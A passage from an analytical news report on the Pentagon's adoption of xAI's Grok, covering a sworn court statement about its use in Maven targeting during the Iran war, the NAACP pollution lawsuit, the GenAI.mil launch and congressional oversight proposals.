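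The department did not start using a model as soon as it signed an agreement. On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude across its classified systems. A week later, the government told a court that one of those models was already essential. Both accounts could be accurate, because officials can use a model in one classified system while testing it for others.

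### A pollution lawsuit reveals Grok's military role

The court case was about pollution in Mississippi, not weapons. On 14 April the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), an American civil rights organisation, sued xAI (Law360, *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People et al v. X.AI*, 2026). xAI and a related company, MZX Tech, were running 27 gas turbines at Southaven, near Memphis, to power the Colossus data centres, where xAI trains and runs Grok. The NAACP alleged that the companies had never obtained the permits that would have required the best available pollution controls. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reported the NAACP's claim that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides close to tens of thousands of people. xAI says the turbines are temporary and that it did nothing unlawful.

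On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side and have it dismissed. It supported the request with a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, who had become head of the CDAO in January. Stanley had good reason to stress Grok's importance, because his statement was meant to persuade a judge that disrupting xAI's power supply would harm national defence. But he was under oath and ran the office that distributes AI across the Pentagon, so he is a strong witness on whether the military was using Grok at all.

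He said the department relied on "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products, which he called the Grok Gov Model, and had deployed the model in Maven to support "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combines data from many sources, and that senior officials have said the Pentagon relied on it in the Iran war to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

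Stanley's most quoted claim concerned that war, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. He wrote that "MSS frontier workflows" had allowed American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours (The Debrief, 2026). MSS is the Maven Smart System, and "frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models, whoever makes them. He then called this a testament to the efficiency that the Grok Gov Model had made possible. He did not say how Grok was connected to the Maven workflows, or that it had proposed, checked or ranked any of the targets.

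News reports often made that connection for him. The Debrief reported that Grok itself had fired thousands of missiles, but the passages it quoted from Stanley do not support this. The Agence France-Presse story published as Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* was more careful in its text, attributing the 2,000 targets to Maven. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* noted that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own.

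### Whether Grok helped in the first strikes

The dates make it doubtful that Grok played a large role in the opening strikes. The campaign began on 28 February, and Terrill placed the 96 hours in its first four days, but Middle East Eye's *US used Musk’s Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026) noted that Stanley had given no specific dates. If Terrill is right, the 96 hours began only five days after Axios described Claude as the only model available in the classified systems. Stanley wrote of the "enormous resources required for initial certification" on secret and top-secret networks, so it is hard to believe that the Pentagon certified Grok, connected it to Maven and trained operators in less than a week.

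Claude was certainly used in the war. Futurism recalled reports from the time of the strikes that military personnel had used it to select some targets, and the government acknowledged in March that it was still in use, according to Agence France-Presse. The Pentagon may have been preparing Grok for some time before the deal became public, or the 96 hours may have come later in the campaign. Most likely, several models were used in Maven at different times, and Stanley used the system's best-known result to illustrate the value of one of them. Nobody has published a log or an after-action report that would separate their contributions.

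Stanley's other figures have the same weakness. He wrote that Maven users processed nearly two billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day on the top-secret network. That is about 1.5 billion words, far too many for a small trial, but in the published accounts Stanley did not say what share went through Grok.

Stanley also described xAI as one of only three providers able to sustain operations across secret and top-secret networks, and Grok as one of four proprietary models capable of supporting national security work. The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* merged the two counts and said that four models ran on those networks. The count of three providers matters more for Grok's standing. Six weeks after eight companies had signed agreements, only three could, by Stanley's account, operate at both levels. Some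 of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing, but the gap suggests that certification had become a serious barrier and that xAI had already met the requirements.

### Speed and accuracy

Stanley cited the 2,000 targets as evidence of efficiency. Over 96 hours, they average about one every three minutes. Many teams work at once, so this average does not show how long a person spent checking each target. The pace makes that more important to know, but Stanley's published remarks do not include it. Terrill noted that Stanley had not explained how operators used Grok in combat missions.

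Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, writing for the Lieber Institute at West Point, doubted that faster targeting had made the war more precise. In passages quoted by The Debrief, they cited a count of up to 1,700 civilian deaths by May and warned of "new layers of abstraction between decision-makers and the consequences of their actions". They were criticizing AI in targeting generally. Civilian deaths can result from old intelligence, a bad decision or a weapon that misses, so it is impossible to tell from the total alone whether a language model contributed.

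The bombing of a primary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children, raised the most questions. Klare cited a New York Times report that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Military officials would not tell Futurism whether Claude had played a part. Middle East Eye observed that Stanley's statement also leaves open whether Grok was in use that day. No public evidence connects Grok to the strike, and the timetable of its introduction makes a connection less likely, but the Pentagon has not ruled one out.

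### What xAI told the appeals court

On 12 October, xAI made a stronger claim than Stanley had, telling the court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in an unnamed, continuing conflict (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting*, 2026). xAI made the claim in a brief supporting the government's request to pause the proceedings in the NAACP's case. The government had appealed after the trial judge indicated that it would not be allowed to join the case.

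xAI cited declarations already filed in the lower court for this claim, so its brief adds little independent evidence to Stanley's statement. xAI also had billions of dollars at stake, by its own estimate. The brief does show that the company is willing to present its model to a court as a targeting tool.

Stanley and xAI also made different arguments about electricity. Stanley warned that losing Colossus 2 would make it harder for xAI to train later versions of Grok, and would remove spare capacity that the Pentagon might suddenly need in a crisis. Neither point means that the model already in Maven would stop working. xAI argued that without the turbines "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function". If that includes the military version, the Pentagon has recreated some of the dependence on a single supplier that Emil Michael said he wanted to escape. If it means only the public product,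 the threat to military operations is smaller than the brief suggests. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when xAI filed.

### Grok arrives on GenAI.mil

The Department of War opened Grok for Government on GenAI.mil on 31 August, 231 days after Hegseth said it would go live "later this month". It had a new brand, Starshield AI, named after SpaceX's military satellite business. It was approved for IL5, as the Pentagon had announced the previous December, so the launch did not give the general workforce access to the version of Grok in Maven.

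No public explanation for the delay has appeared, so any account of its cause is a guess. The security grade is not an obvious cause, because the Pentagon had called Grok's capabilities "newly IL5-certified" in December. Officials might have held Grok back over the sexualised images or the internal warnings, but Parnell was still promising a launch "in the very near future" on the day the Journal published those warnings. The Pentagon announced ChatGPT for the portal in February and launched it on the same day as Grok, which suggests a shared cause, such as the work of adding any second supplier to a portal built around Gemini. xAI's merger into SpaceX may also have complicated the paperwork.

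Whatever the cause, the Pentagon moved far more slowly than Hegseth had demanded in his January memo. Grok was supporting targeting on a top-secret network at least eleven weeks before office workers could use it for unclassified tasks such as summarising a report.

The portal version offers three reasoning modes (auto, fast and expert), customisable workspaces, projects that persist between sessions, and "playbooks" for repeated tasks. The Pentagon's examples, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, were market research for procurement staff and supply-chain management for logisticians. The features and examples reported from the launch announcement do not include live data from X, which had been the main selling point in December. The Pentagon may have dropped it, postponed it or left it out of the publicity. If staff do not have it, adversaries have one fewer way to feed Grok false material.

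MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that GenAI.mil had attracted more than 1.7 million unique users since December, over half of the Pentagon's staff. The Pentagon gave that figure on the day Grok arrived, so nearly all of them must have joined to use Gemini. The Pentagon appears to have published no figure for Grok, so outsiders can't tell whether staff have adopted it.

### How well the military version works

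Michael gave the only public official comparison of the models. On 10 September he told reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and had found Grok "way faster than both of them". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reported his estimate that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Claude, and his statement that Maven had moved "months ago". Michael expected to finish the move by the end of September.

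Speed is useful in a system that processes so much text, and Michael was presumably passing on what users had told him. But he had led the break with Anthropic, and he gave no figures on accuracy, mistakes or refusals. He praised ChatGPT because users preferred it and Grok because it was fast, which is compatible with Allen's view in February that Grok was the weaker model overall. A fast model that users trust less may still suit simple tasks. In targeting, saving a few seconds would not justify more errors, and the Pentagon has released nothing that shows whether Grok makes more.

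Staff had mixed opinions of the unclassified portal, though their comments were about GenAI.mil in general rather than Grok. One official told Vincent that subordinates now had to run any work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, this official could not connect other software to the models, build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. Access to agents may vary, because in July members of the portal's task force were training sailors in Hawaii to build them. For staff with these restrictions, adding Grok provided another chatbot but did not remove the obstacles they complained about.

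Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon could still affect Grok's position there. In late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (see also Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said in September that the label still applied because of a second case, before the appeals court in Washington. Even if Claude returned, the Pentagon would have little reason to remove Grok, since Michael's stated policy is to keep several models available.

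### Oversight by Congress

As of early December 2026, no incident involving Grok on a Pentagon network appears to have been made public, nor has any independent audit of the military version. The lack of reported incidents is weak reassurance about the classified systems, because the Pentagon would normally keep such a failure secret. Ofcom and Canada's privacy commissioner could demand information from X or xAI about the public chatbot, but outsiders depend on what the Pentagon chooses to release about the military version. The Pentagon's most detailed account so far came out because the Justice Department needed it in court.

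By mid-June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had introduced a bill to reserve military decisions affecting human lives for people and to restrict AI in nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to The Debrief. Its limits would apply to every supplier, but it does not appear to have become law. The bill overlaps with the exceptions that Anthropic tried to write into its contract, but it avoids Michael's objection that a company should not make policy for the country, because Congress would be making it. It would also restrict the use of Grok without any change to xAI's agreement, because a use that Congress had banned would no longer be lawful.
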